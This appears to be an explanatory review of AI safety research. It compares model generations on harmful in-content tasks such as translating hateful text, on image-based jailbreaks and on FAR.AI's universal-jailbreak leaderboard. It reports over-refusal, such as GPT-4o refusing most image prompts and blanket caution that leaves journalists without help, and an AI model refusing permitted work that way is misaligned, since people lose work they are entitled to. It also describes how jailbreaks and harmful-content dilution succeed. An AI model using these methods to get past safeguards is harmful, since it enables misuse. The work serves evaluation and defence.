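| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0613 | 4.035 | 0.448 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1106 | 3.577 | 0.402 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0125 | 3.981 | 0.435 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | preview | 1.698 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024-04-09 | 1.905 | 0.217 |

One update to GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced harmful responses, and the next reversed most of the reduction. The update to GPT-4 Turbo increased them by 0.207 per text. Here, too, nine times the task rate does not quite match the number per text. For the GPT-4 Turbo preview, the two differ by 0.11, about half the update's apparent effect. Both measures changed in the same direction with every update, so the changes are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain. Chu and colleagues also noticed that the better-performing versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo were riskier.

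### Translation is the riskiest task

Across the nine models, translations were harmful most often, at 51.2%. The rate was 40.0% for summaries, 35.2% for explanations, 32.5% for stories, 31.9% for polished texts and 26.8% for extensions. It was only 14.5% for suggestions on spreading the text, 9.5% for posts in its style and 7.1% for posts on its topic.

Chu and colleagues also had a language model score how closely each harmful response followed the user's text, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully based on it). Harmful translations, summaries and polished texts averaged above 4.9, so almost everything harmful in them was already in the document. This is one reason people disagree about whether such output counts as a failure.

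When extending a text, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful response 35.4% of the time, compared with 12.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. Its harmful extensions also stuck less closely to the user's text, with a score of 4.137 against 4.939. Its worse result therefore seems to come partly from adding more material of its own, and not only from passing on what the user supplied.

When asked to write posts about the invented ethnic group in the style of the user's text, Gemini 3 Pro produced harmful posts for 41.4% of the texts, compared with 0.1% for GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini's harmful posts had an average score of only 1.779 for closeness to the user's text, so the model must have supplied most of the harmful content itself.

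### Harmful passages inside longer documents

In the main experiment the user's text is entirely harmful, but a real document may contain only one hateful paragraph. Chu and colleagues tested this case with six of the older models: Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They shortened the 94 hate texts to about 100 tokens each and placed them among harmless passages. People labelled the results because the automatic classifiers became unreliable when harmful and harmless text were mixed.

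In one test, models had to translate a whole document of five passages, one of them hateful, and the position of the hateful passage varied. The better-protected models were most likely to translate the hateful passage when it was somewhere in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna produced fewer harmful translations when it was there, but only because they tended to skip the middle of the document.

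This test casts doubt on the improvement from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Llama 3 had by far the best score in the main experiment, but it produced a harmful translation 80.0% of the time when the hateful passage came third. Llama 2's worst result was 51.1%, when the passage came fourth. Llama 3 may have done worse here because it is better at translating a whole document without leaving anything out. Even so, a user who uploads a long document may get less protection from Llama 3 than from Llama 2.

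Further tests varied how much of the document was harmful. When one of ten passages was harmful instead of all ten, the rate of harmful translations rose by 49 percentage points for Gemma, 34 for Llama 2, 32 for GPT-4 Turbo and 29 for Llama 3. The rate barely changed for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rarely refused to translate anything.

Repeating one hateful passage until the input approached its maximum length raised Llama 3's rate by up to 21 points and Llama 2's by up to 8, but barely changed the other models' rates. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 30 points lower for five different hateful passages than for five copies of the same one. Models apparently recognize a document as hateful more easily when its hateful passages vary.

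Chu and colleagues found that separate guard models also miss many harmful passages when harmless text surrounds them. None of these tests of longer documents compares GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 without filters, so it is unclear whether the newer model is better or worse at spotting such passages.

### Do models fail to recognise the harm?

A model might translate a hateful text because it cannot recognize the hate, or because it can but doesn't check. Chu and colleagues believe that failing to check is a major cause. To test this, they had the same six older models translate the 94 hate texts under three instructions. One gave only the task, one told the model to skip any safety check, and one told it to check the text for violations first and then think step by step.

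Telling the models not to check the text for harmful content made little difference, apparently because most of them had not been checking anyway. The exception was GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate of harmful translations rose by 23 points. Telling the models to check first lowered the rate to below 5% for five of the six, and from 100% to 27.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In more than 93.5% of cases, the models acted on their own judgement, refusing to translate text they had called harmful and translating text they had not.

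The result shows that these models can often recognise hateful text, but not that a check-first instruction would work well in a product. Every text in the test was harmful, so a model that treated all text as harmful would have done just as well.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) distinguishes between discriminability, which is how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and response bias, which is how readily it refuses in general. As the title states, system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) mainly change response bias.

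Suppose a model refuses to translate 20% of hateful texts and 1% of harmless ones, and an instruction to check first raises its refusals of hateful texts to 96%. If it then refuses only 2% of harmless texts, the instruction has made it much better at telling the two apart. If it refuses 50% of harmless texts, most of the apparent gain comes from greater caution, and many journalists and historians will find the model useless. The experiment by Chu and colleagues cannot distinguish these outcomes because it included no harmless texts.

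Two kinds of protection also conflict in the prompts listed in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. Some prompts tell the model to treat supplied text as material to process and ignore any instructions inside it. This is a sensible defense against prompt injection, but a model that followed it literally would translate the extremist leaflet. The more detailed prompts therefore also tell the model to refuse the unsafe part, or give only a general version, if the task itself would enable harm.

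Another experiment by Chu and colleagues supports the idea that models scrutinize supplied text less than what they write from their own knowledge. They asked models to use a hateful text to write posts about a fictional character, either relying on that text alone or adding their own knowledge. Restricting the models to the supplied text raised the rate of harmful posts by 32 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 23 for Vicuna, 13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9 for Gemma. Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced no harmful posts under either instruction.

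Newer models can reason at length before they answer, and might make the missing check without being told to. Some evidence for this comes from computer-use agents, which are models that operate software for a person. *SEAM* (2026) reports that, on one group of tasks, DS-V4.1 took a harmful action in 81.4% of runs without extended reasoning and in 53.7% with a high level of reasoning. When the person making the request had stated the risk, the rate fell from 58.0% to 18.5%.

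More reasoning helped DS-V4.1 considerably, but the agent still took many harmful actions, and on the first group of tasks it nearly always acted without warning anyone. Booking or confirming something in an app is a different task from translating a leaflet, so the figures may not carry over. They do suggest that the reasoning setting matters for in-content harm, much as it did for Gemini 3 Pro's attempts at persuasion. Chu and colleagues left most settings at their defaults. They also did not include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3 in the check-first experiment, so it is unclear whether the newest models they tested also fail to check, or check and then decide to continue.

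### Training that concentrates on direct requests

The usual explanation for why a model would check a question but not a document is that developers train models to refuse harmful questions but rarely show them harmful documents attached to ordinary tasks. Chu and colleagues looked for such cases in hh-rlhf, which they describe as the largest public dataset for training models on human feedback. They read 500 examples and found none that resembled a translation task.

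That is weak evidence about commercial models. Even if 0.6% of the dataset were translation examples, a sample of 500 would contain none about one time in twenty. More importantly, OpenAI and Google may train their models on quite different data.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) reached the same explanation earlier, in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*. They collected 6,985 harmful documents by jailbreaking two models, then gave such documents to Llama 2 with tasks like translation, summarisation and correcting capital letters. How often the model processed a document depended strongly on the task. They suggest that developers train models on ordinary tasks such as summarisation mainly to make them useful, and on questions and answers to make them safe.

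Their ranking of tasks was the reverse of Chu and colleagues'. Llama 2 refused translation most often and summarisation least often. Google's Gemini Pro, an early Gemini model, summarised 28 of 100 harmful documents but translated only 4. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, the much later Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful translations of 61.4% of the texts.

The two tests differ too much to show a huge decline in Gemini's safety. Fu, Li and colleagues started their 2023 test from requests such as "How to make a bomb?", while the 2026 test by Chu and colleagues had no category for weapons or crime. Fu, Li and colleagues also counted every document that a model processed, whereas Chu and colleagues counted only harmful output. A bland summary of a harmful document would therefore count in the 2023 test but might not in the 2026 one, which could explain why summarisation looked worse in 2023.

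Fu and colleagues also found that Llama 2 translated harmful documents much more often if it had already summarised them. The smaller version they tested translated 29.2% of the documents after a summary, compared with about 7.7% without one, a figure implied by the increase they report. Testing a model with a single translation request can therefore underestimate how often it would translate the same document in an ordinary conversation.

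If missing training examples are the cause, adding them should help. In *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 1 and Llama 2 on harmful documents, each paired with an ordinary task and a refusal. They included 20,000 harmless examples so that the models would not learn to refuse everything. They then tested whether training on one task changed how the models handled four others.

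Training Llama 2 to refuse to summarise harmful documents carried over to other tasks to some extent, but the model still processed a large share of the documents. After training on ten refusals, it processed 93.5% of the harmful documents under the other tasks. The rate fell to 38.0% with 500 refusals, but rose to 46.3% with 2,000.

The training also made the models less useful, but it affected the newer Llama 2 much less than Llama 1. After training with 500 refusals spread across the tasks, Llama 1 summarised only 29% of harmless news articles, while Llama 2 summarised 96%. Llama 2 was better at learning which documents to refuse, but it needed examples to do so. This fits the mixed results across generations, since a newer model may learn safe behaviour more easily but still not show it if its developer never trains for it.

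*Multitask-Bench* also found weak safeguards for translation, as well as for classification, with models answering 73–92% of harmful prompts. Fine-tuning models to translate or write code weakened their safeguards most. A company that fine-tunes a well-protected model for translation could therefore lose some of that protection, whatever the model's generation. As in *Cross-Task Defense*, training on safety examples from several tasks reduced the problem.

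There is also some evidence that refusing a direct request and refusing a task on sensitive text are different processes. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) identified a single pattern, or direction, in the internal signals of a small Llama 3.1 model that accounts for much of its refusal of harmful requests. Removing it lowered the refusal rate for such requests from 68% to 20%.

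Refusals to translate or classify sensitive text overlapped only partly with this pattern and differed from task to task. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal signals which task it was performing almost from the first layer, while signs of whether it would refuse became clear only in later layers. If models generally work this way, strengthening their refusal of direct requests might not change how they handle translations.

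Maskey and colleagues tested only one model. They count a refusal to translate a question about making chlorine gas as an error, whereas Chu and colleagues would want the model to stop. The instructions for each task were also always worded the same way, which made the tasks easy to tell apart.

Missing training examples may explain why models of any age process harmful documents, but they should have affected GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 alike, so they do not explain why GPT-5.2 did worse. Something else must have changed between the two, such as OpenAI's policy on violent material, how much the model reasons by default, or the balance between safety and helpfulness in its training. Chu and colleagues suggest that developers may have relaxed content limits to improve performance, but their experiment did not test this.

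## The view that newer models are often no safer: harmful images and mixed prompts

Chu and colleagues gave their models only text, but people also upload photographs, screenshots and memes. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave two generations of models from four developers the same prompts, half of which included an image. When they counted every rating of at least mild harm, the newer GPT and Claude models did worse than the ones they replaced, while the newer Pixtral and Qwen models did better.

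This is weaker evidence of decline than it first appears. The result for GPT reverses if mild harm is left out, and different people rated the older and newer models.

### How an image can carry harm

An image can contribute to a harmful request in several ways. Ford and colleagues used three of them in their 363 prompts with images:

- Text shown in the picture (89 prompts). The picture contains the words of the harmful request, so the user does not have to type them.
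- A harmless picture beside harmful text (211 prompts). For example, a user uploads a photograph of a pop singer and asks for her home address. The photograph only tells the model whom the user means.
- A harmful picture beside a neutral request (63 prompts). For example, a user uploads a misleading political meme and asks for a longer version to convince a friend.

The meme prompt is a case of in-content harm, because expanding a text is an ordinary task but the text itself is harmful. Most of the other prompts are closer to direct harmful requests or jailbreaks.

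Sometimes the danger appears only when the model combines the picture with the question. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpers Become Hazards*, give the example of a user who photographs a potted plant on top of an air conditioner and asks whether it makes the room look better. The question is innocent, but vibrations could make the plant fall and injure someone.

Models often miss harm that depends on interpreting a scene. *Reading Scene States* (2026) tested eight models on 375 pairs of images and questions that involved this kind of harm. All eight gave harmful help, in 45.6% to 72.3% of attempts. The visual style of the images made little difference.

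### Why refusal learned on text may not carry over

A model that accepts images converts each picture into internal signals that it can process together with those for words. If its developer used mainly text examples to train it to refuse harmful requests, it may have learned to refuse only when it detects signals typical of harmful text. A picture with the same meaning may produce different signals and so not trigger a refusal.

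*MMAligner* (2026) describes this problem in terms of a boundary between refusals and answers in the model's internal signals. Unsafe typed prompts mostly fell on the refusal side, but unsafe prompts with images often fell on the answer side. The boundary still worked, so the model could still refuse, but these image prompts did not trigger a refusal. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites a related finding that the refusal signal collapses in a model's middle layers when the picture and the text conflict.

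Learning to read images might also disrupt safety training on text. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) suggests this as one reason why Gemma 3, the first Gemma generation to accept images, was less safe than Gemma 2.

Yet images do not always make models easier to misuse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, gave 16 models the same harmful instructions as typed text and as words in a picture. GPT-5 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. The typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time and the pictured ones 40.6%. Models misread some of the pictures, but typed instructions still succeeded more often after misunderstood prompts were excluded, at 50.9% compared with 42.3%.

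In the same study, an image's content affected the success of attacks more than its presence did. Attacks without an image succeeded 34.8% of the time. Adding a blank image, random noise or a nature photograph raised the rate by at most 2.2 percentage points, while pictures related to the request raised it by 8 to 13 points. Pictures suggesting that the user had permission produced the largest increase.

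Some models become more cautious when they receive an image. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that merely attaching an image could raise refusals of borderline requests by 23 to 51 points, and that telling the model to disregard the image did not remove the effect. Other models in the study showed no such effect. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) also found that stronger models responded more cautiously when a conversation included an image.

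Generations are harder to compare if the older model refuses almost any prompt that includes an image. A successor that doesn't may produce more harmful answers even if it is better at recognising harmful pictures.

### The same prompts for two generations

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* comes from three researchers at Appen, a data-annotation company that therefore has a commercial interest in the kind of human-rated testing the paper recommends.

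Twenty-six red teamers, people experienced in attacking models to find their weaknesses, wrote 726 prompts for Appen. Half included an image, and each of these had a text-only equivalent. The prompts were requests for help with illegal activities (334), unethical activities (256) or disinformation (136), and often used jailbreak techniques such as role play.

Ford and colleagues sent every prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Mistral's Pixtral 12B and Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus, and later to a successor of each. Each prompt started a new conversation. Annotators rated the responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model wrote them. They gave 82,256 ratings in total, 47,408 for the older models and 34,848 for the newer ones.

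The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) from the paper's appendix. ASR here is in effect the share of ratings above 1, so a rating of "mildly harmful" counts as much as one of "extremely harmful".

| Older → newer model | All prompts | With image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 0.19 → 0.27 | 0.09 → 0.27 | 0.30 → 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09 → 0.19 | 0.05 → 0.19 | 0.12 → 0.20 |
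| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 0.62 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.50 | 0.63 → 0.60 |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 0.39 → 0.34 | 0.47 → 0.35 | 0.31 → 0.33 |

Claude had the lowest ASR in both generations, followed by GPT, Qwen and Pixtral. No family's overall ASR changed by more than 10 percentage points between generations, whereas Claude and Pixtral differed by 53 points among the older models and 36 among the newer ones.

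The largest changes were on prompts with images. GPT's attack success rate tripled on these prompts but fell slightly on text alone. Claude's rose on both, but more on prompts with images. Pixtral and Qwen improved most on prompts with images, so images did not become a bigger weakness for every model.

Of the four comparisons, the GPT and Claude ones are better examples of one generation replacing another. Pixtral Large is a much bigger model than Pixtral 12B, and Qwen Omni belongs to a different product line from Qwen VL Plus. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.

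### Which figures fit together

Some of the numbers in the paper contradict each other. Ford and colleagues report that GPT's attack success rate (ASR) changed by +8% overall, +18% with images and −4% on text alone, which matches the appendix if "%" means percentage points. But the main text gives GPT-4o different scores from the appendix, 0.067 with images and 0.043 on text alone. It lists GPT-5 at 0.274 and 0.262, so by those figures GPT's ASR rose by about 21 points with images and 22 on text alone, which contradicts the reported 4-point fall on text.

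The Claude figures have the same problem. The main text puts Claude Sonnet 3.5 below 0.03 on both kinds of prompt and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.19 to 0.20. That implies a rise of at least 16 points, but the paper reports 10.

An earlier paper on the older models probably explains most of the mismatch. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) used a statistical model to estimate the chance that an attack would succeed, and got 0.067 for GPT-4o, 0.028 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 0.715 for Pixtral 12B. The later paper's main text reports nearly the same numbers but calls them ASRs. Such estimates describe a typical prompt, so they can be far below the average when a minority of prompts cause most of the harm. They also cover image and text prompts together, so 0.067 is not GPT-4o's score on images alone. The origin of the 0.043 is unclear.

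The appendix is more reliable because the published counts of ratings largely confirm it. For GPT-5, 2,318 of 8,712 ratings were above 1, which is 26.6%, or 0.27 rounded. The other overall scores also match, except for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Its ratings give 10.7%, which matches the 0.11 that Van Doren and Ford published rather than the later paper's 0.09. So Claude's rise was probably between 8 and 9 points.

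### More mild harm, but not always more serious harm

The same counts show how the results change if only more harmful responses count as failures. Ford and colleagues did not publish these totals, which are calculated from their data for image and text prompts combined.

| Model | Mildly harmful or worse | Moderately harmful or worse | Very or extremely harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
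| GPT-5 | 26.6% | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.7% | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.1% | 8.2% | 4.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | 62.4% | 53.4% | 37.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 54.9% | 43.4% | 29.2% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 38.6% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| Qwen Omni | 33.9% | 26.9% | 18.2% |

GPT's apparent decline in safety comes entirely from an increase in "mildly harmful" ratings, from 4.0% to 13.9%. Every more serious category except "moderately harmful" shrank. If only moderate or worse harm is counted, three of the four successors were safer than their predecessors.

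The exception is Claude, whose successor did worse at all three levels in the table but still had the lowest rate of moderate or worse harm among the newer models.

### Fewer stock refusals

Annotators also marked what the paper calls default refusals, generic replies such as "I can't help with that." The share of ratings with this mark fell from 62.8% for GPT-4o to 0.4% for GPT-5, from 12.9% to 1.4% for Claude, and from 2.1% to 0.8% for Pixtral, but rose from 31.1% to 40.0% for Qwen.

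GPT-4o gave these stock refusals mostly to prompts with images. Ford and colleagues estimate that it gave one 83% of the time for a typical image prompt and 40% of the time for a typical text-only prompt. For GPT-5, both figures were 0.1% or less. This drop probably explains much of the tripling of GPT's ASR on images. GPT-4o was hard to misuse with images because it refused most prompts that included them, perhaps including many harmless ones. Every prompt in the test was adversarial, so the results can't show how often it refused harmless prompts.

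A model can give fewer default refusals without complying more often. It may instead explain why it won't help or offer a safe alternative, and annotators would then rate the response 1 (harmless) without marking a default refusal. 73% of GPT-5's ratings were a 1 with no default refusal marked. OpenAI may have reduced default refusals deliberately, as its "safe completion" measure suggests.

Excluding stock refusals, 52% of ratings of GPT-4o's responses indicated some harm, compared with 27% for GPT-5. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5's figure includes responses to many prompts that GPT-4o had refused. Still, it suggests that GPT-5 responded more safely when it engaged with a prompt, while GPT-4o relied on refusing more often.

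Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low scores to frequent refusals and write that Claude had the highest default refusal rate in both generations. But in their own counts, GPT-4o had the highest rate among the older models and Qwen Omni had the highest among the newer ones. Claude may often decline in its own words, which annotators would not have marked as a default refusal, though the published counts do not show how often it did so.

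### Different annotators for old and new models

Seventeen annotators rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones. The appendix refers to 29 participants, so these were apparently two separate groups. A stricter second group would make the newer models look more harmful even if their responses were no worse.

How much this matters depends on how the ASR is calculated. Ford and colleagues describe it as showing whether a model produced any harmful content on a given prompt. Suppose a single harmful rating made a response count as harmful, and each annotator had an independent 5% chance of giving that rating to a borderline response. A group of 17 would then count the response as harmful 58% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁷), and a group of 12 would do so 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). The newer models would look safer because fewer annotators rated them.

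The published ASRs match shares of ratings, so the size of the group should not bias them, but its strictness could. Annotators disagreed most often about whether a response was "not at all harmful" or "mildly harmful", and the ASR depends on that distinction. If the second group had instead chosen "not at all harmful" for just over half of the GPT-5 responses it rated "mildly harmful", GPT's overall rise would disappear. Claude's rise would disappear only if the group had done so for almost four fifths of Claude's "mildly harmful" ratings.

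A generally stricter second group of annotators cannot explain all the results, because Pixtral's and Qwen's scores improved. But the second group may have used "mildly harmful" more readily. Excluding stock refusals, the share of "mildly harmful" ratings rose in all four families, from 10.8% to 13.9% for GPT, 5.7% to 11.1% for Claude, 9.2% to 11.6% for Pixtral and 11.3% to 11.6% for Qwen. Either stricter annotators or real changes in the models could have caused this rise.

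Ford and colleagues tried to account for such differences with an ordinal mixed model, a type of regression for ratings that have an order but no fixed spacing. For a rating Y and each cut-off k from 1 to 4, it works roughly like this:

log odds(Y > k) = m + p + a − θₖ

Here m is the effect of the AI model and the type of input, p is how readily the prompt produces harmful answers, a is the annotator's strictness, and θₖ is the position of the cut-off. The full version also includes the annotators' age and gender.

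On prompts with images, m rose by about 1.4 from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which multiplies the odds of a higher harm rating by about four. It rose by 1.2 for Claude and fell by 0.8 for Pixtral and 0.7 for Qwen. On text-only prompts, m fell by 0.7 for GPT and 0.4 for Pixtral, rose by 0.2 for Claude and did not change for Qwen. The margin of error on GPT's rise with images is about ±0.5. If the other margins are similar, Claude's rise is clear only on prompts with images.

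The regression can adjust for some annotators being stricter than others within a group, but because nobody rated both generations, it can't separate the effect of a stricter second group from that of worse new models. The comparison relies on the assumption that the two groups came from the same population. Having the second group rate a sample of the older models' responses would have tested that assumption.

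The regression has two further weaknesses. It uses the same m at every cut-off, although GPT's ratings moved in opposite directions at different cut-offs. Ford and colleagues also acknowledge that the calculation did not fully converge, meaning the software did not settle on a best set of estimates.

Only the 63 prompts with a harmful picture and neutral text closely resemble uploading a poster and asking for a transcription. Ford and colleagues estimate that such attacks succeeded about 20% of the time, but this figure combines all eight models, so it doesn't show whether successors got better or worse at this task.

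### Whether other image benchmarks agree

Other benchmarks do not show a consistent trend either. Most test many models once, so they contain only a few comparisons between generations.

Wang and colleagues tested older and newer models from the Qwen and GLM families. They combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of wording the request, five kinds of picture and two ways of presenting the instruction, giving 16,320 prompts per model. *UniSAFE* (2026) compared Show-o with Show-o2, two models that can interpret and generate images. Lou and colleagues tested several LLaVA models on everyday dangers such as the potted plant.

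| Benchmark | Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Substantial harmful help (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 59.5% | Qwen3-VL-8B: 19.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Substantial harmful help (lower is better) | GLM-4.1V-9B: 72.2% | GLM-4.6V: 78.4% |
| *UniSAFE* | Attack success when interpreting images (lower is better) | Show-o: 5.3% | Show-o2: 39.9% |
| Lou and colleagues | Explained the danger (higher is better) | LLaVA-v1.6, two models: 27.2% and 27.6% | LLaVA-OneVision: 37.1% |

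Two of these successors did better and two did worse. In OpenAI's own image tests, GPT-5.6 was roughly on par with earlier models overall.

Like Chu and colleagues' average for GPT, the overall figure for GLM does not show differences between types of harm. The newer model did worse in six of nine areas, including cyber abuse, where the rate rose from 80.7% to 93.1%. It did better on violence, illegal goods and sexual content.

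The test behind the LLaVA result measures a different skill from the others. Lou and colleagues count a response to a dangerous situation as correct only if it identifies the risk and explains it, so they mark a refusal alone as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the 18 models they tested, did this in only 57.2% of cases. A model trained to refuse more often would not improve on this benchmark, though it might do very well on Wang and colleagues' test.

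The benchmarks also rank the safety of current models differently. Wang and colleagues recorded harmful help in 2.2% of GPT-5's responses and 9.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, whereas Appen found a higher ASR for GPT-5. Wang and colleagues' stricter definition of success explains part of the difference. In Appen's data, the two models are close when only ratings of "very harmful" or worse are counted, at 5.5% of ratings for GPT-5 and 4.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 was also the judge in Wang and colleagues' study, and may have rated its own answers leniently.

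Whether Qwen shows a large improvement depends on which newer model is compared. Qwen3-VL-8B gave substantial harmful help in 19.8% of responses, but Qwen3-VL-Plus, from the same generation, did so in 62.0%, slightly more often than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

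## The view that protection follows investment, not the age of the model

Some researchers think a model's protection depends mainly on how much work its developer puts into safeguards and on which kinds of harm that work covers. On this view, a new model may be no safer than the old one if its developer didn't do that work, and models from the same generation can differ in safety. Wang and colleagues tested two models from the Qwen3 generation, and one gave substantial harmful help about three times as often as the other.

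### Davies's evidence

In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies credited improvements in safeguards to targeted work by developers, such as separate classifiers and extra training against attacks. His team at the UK AI Security Institute had by then spent two years breaking models' safeguards. He said that when he entered the field, people thought smarter models might understand a situation well enough to refuse harmful requests whatever an attacker tried, but he had not seen evidence that this was the main reason safeguards had improved.

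Part of his evidence comes from a competition that the institute ran with the security company Grey Swan AI, in which people attacked models in a range of situations. Davies compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. More capable models resisted attacks a little better, but differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies contrasts this slight trend with the fortyfold increase in expert search time between the institute's Model A and Model B.

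A low R² does not show that investment explains the other 90% of the variation. Refusal policies, the choice of attacks and chance could all contribute, and Davies himself calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability.

The two searches that the institute's experts ran on a single model are better evidence. The one for biological misuse took five hours and the other took 10 minutes. Because the model was the same, neither its age nor its capability can explain the difference, although the subject itself may account for part of it.

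### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues compared four developers for FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, by running the same attacks against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They built 1,500 attacks, mostly by combining publicly known techniques. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red teamer designed the other 500.

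The full test contains 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The harmful purpose is explicit in half of the requests, and the other half are for technical information with few legitimate uses.

Timm and colleagues tested in three stages because running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources. In each domain, they first tried each attack on eight requests and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, with the same rule. They then tried the attacks that passed on all 72 requests, where the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applied.

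The totals in this table come from FAR.AI's press release, *Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail once* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
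| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model.

Timm and colleagues used an automated judge that was stricter than the people who checked it. In a sample of 600 responses, it wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If it missed successes at the same rate for every jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and would not count as universal. Grok and Gemini therefore probably had more universal jailbreaks than reported. Claude and GPT had none, but some attacks on them may have fallen just short of the threshold.

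### What the dollar figures measure

The cost figure is the estimated average amount an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. It is roughly the cost of testing one attack divided by the share of attacks that are universal. About one random attack in 16 was universal on Grok 4.5, where the estimated cost per discovery is $58, and about one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it is $278. Each attack therefore cost roughly $4 to test on Grok and $5 on Gemini.

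The figure leaves out the work of building the tools. It also does not measure what a criminal would pay for a finished jailbreak or how much harm the answers could do. Timm and colleagues checked whether responses were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate.

For Claude and GPT, the figure is a statistical lower bound. If 0.3% of all possible random attacks were universal, a random search of 1,000 would still find none about 5% of the time. The researchers can therefore rule out that such jailbreaks are common, but not that they exist.

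The gap in dollars also exaggerates the gap in success rates. Grok had 63 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 random attacks, and the rate for Claude and GPT could be as high as three per 1,000. That would be about a twentyfold difference, while the costs differ by a factor of at least 245. Much of the remaining gap is probably because each test costs more to run on Claude and GPT. Timm and colleagues say other ways of estimating the cost change the amounts but not the ranking.

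*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says $58 is enough to find an attack on Grok that works in every domain. This overstates the result, because the technical report counts any attack that is universal in at least one domain, and the attacks found at random tended to work in only one.

FAR.AI uses the same attacks to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that stop these jailbreaks, and easily found variants, from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI chose this standard because several developers already use defences that can meet it, so a model that falls short is less secure than existing methods allow. A model that meets it may still be vulnerable to other attacks, including adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI left out because they cost too much to run at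 this scale.

### Old and new models on the same test

The models' release dates do not explain these results. When Timm and colleagues first ran their tests, in the week of 29 June 2026, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 were their developers' latest public models. By the second round, in the week of 13 July, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol and SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5. The two new models therefore came out within three weeks of each other, yet the same attacks produced no universal jailbreaks on one and 448 on the other.

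GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both older than Grok 4.5, also had none. A company that chose the newest of these models in July would have done worse than one that kept using GPT-5.5.

Grok 4.5's safeguards improved on Grok 4.3's in only one domain, biology. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose. This is the pattern one would expect if SpaceXAI had worked mainly on biological misuse between the two models.

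Adam Gleave, head of FAR.AI, discussed this unevenness in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the leaderboard. Grok and Gemini were notably more robust on biology requests than on chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosives requests, which suggests that their developers know how to strengthen safeguards but had not done so in every area. Gleave attributed the gap to developers starting with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and to safeguards needing about a year of refinement before they are ready for a product.

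Timm and colleagues also credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed several layers of defences with ChatGPT Agent two months later.

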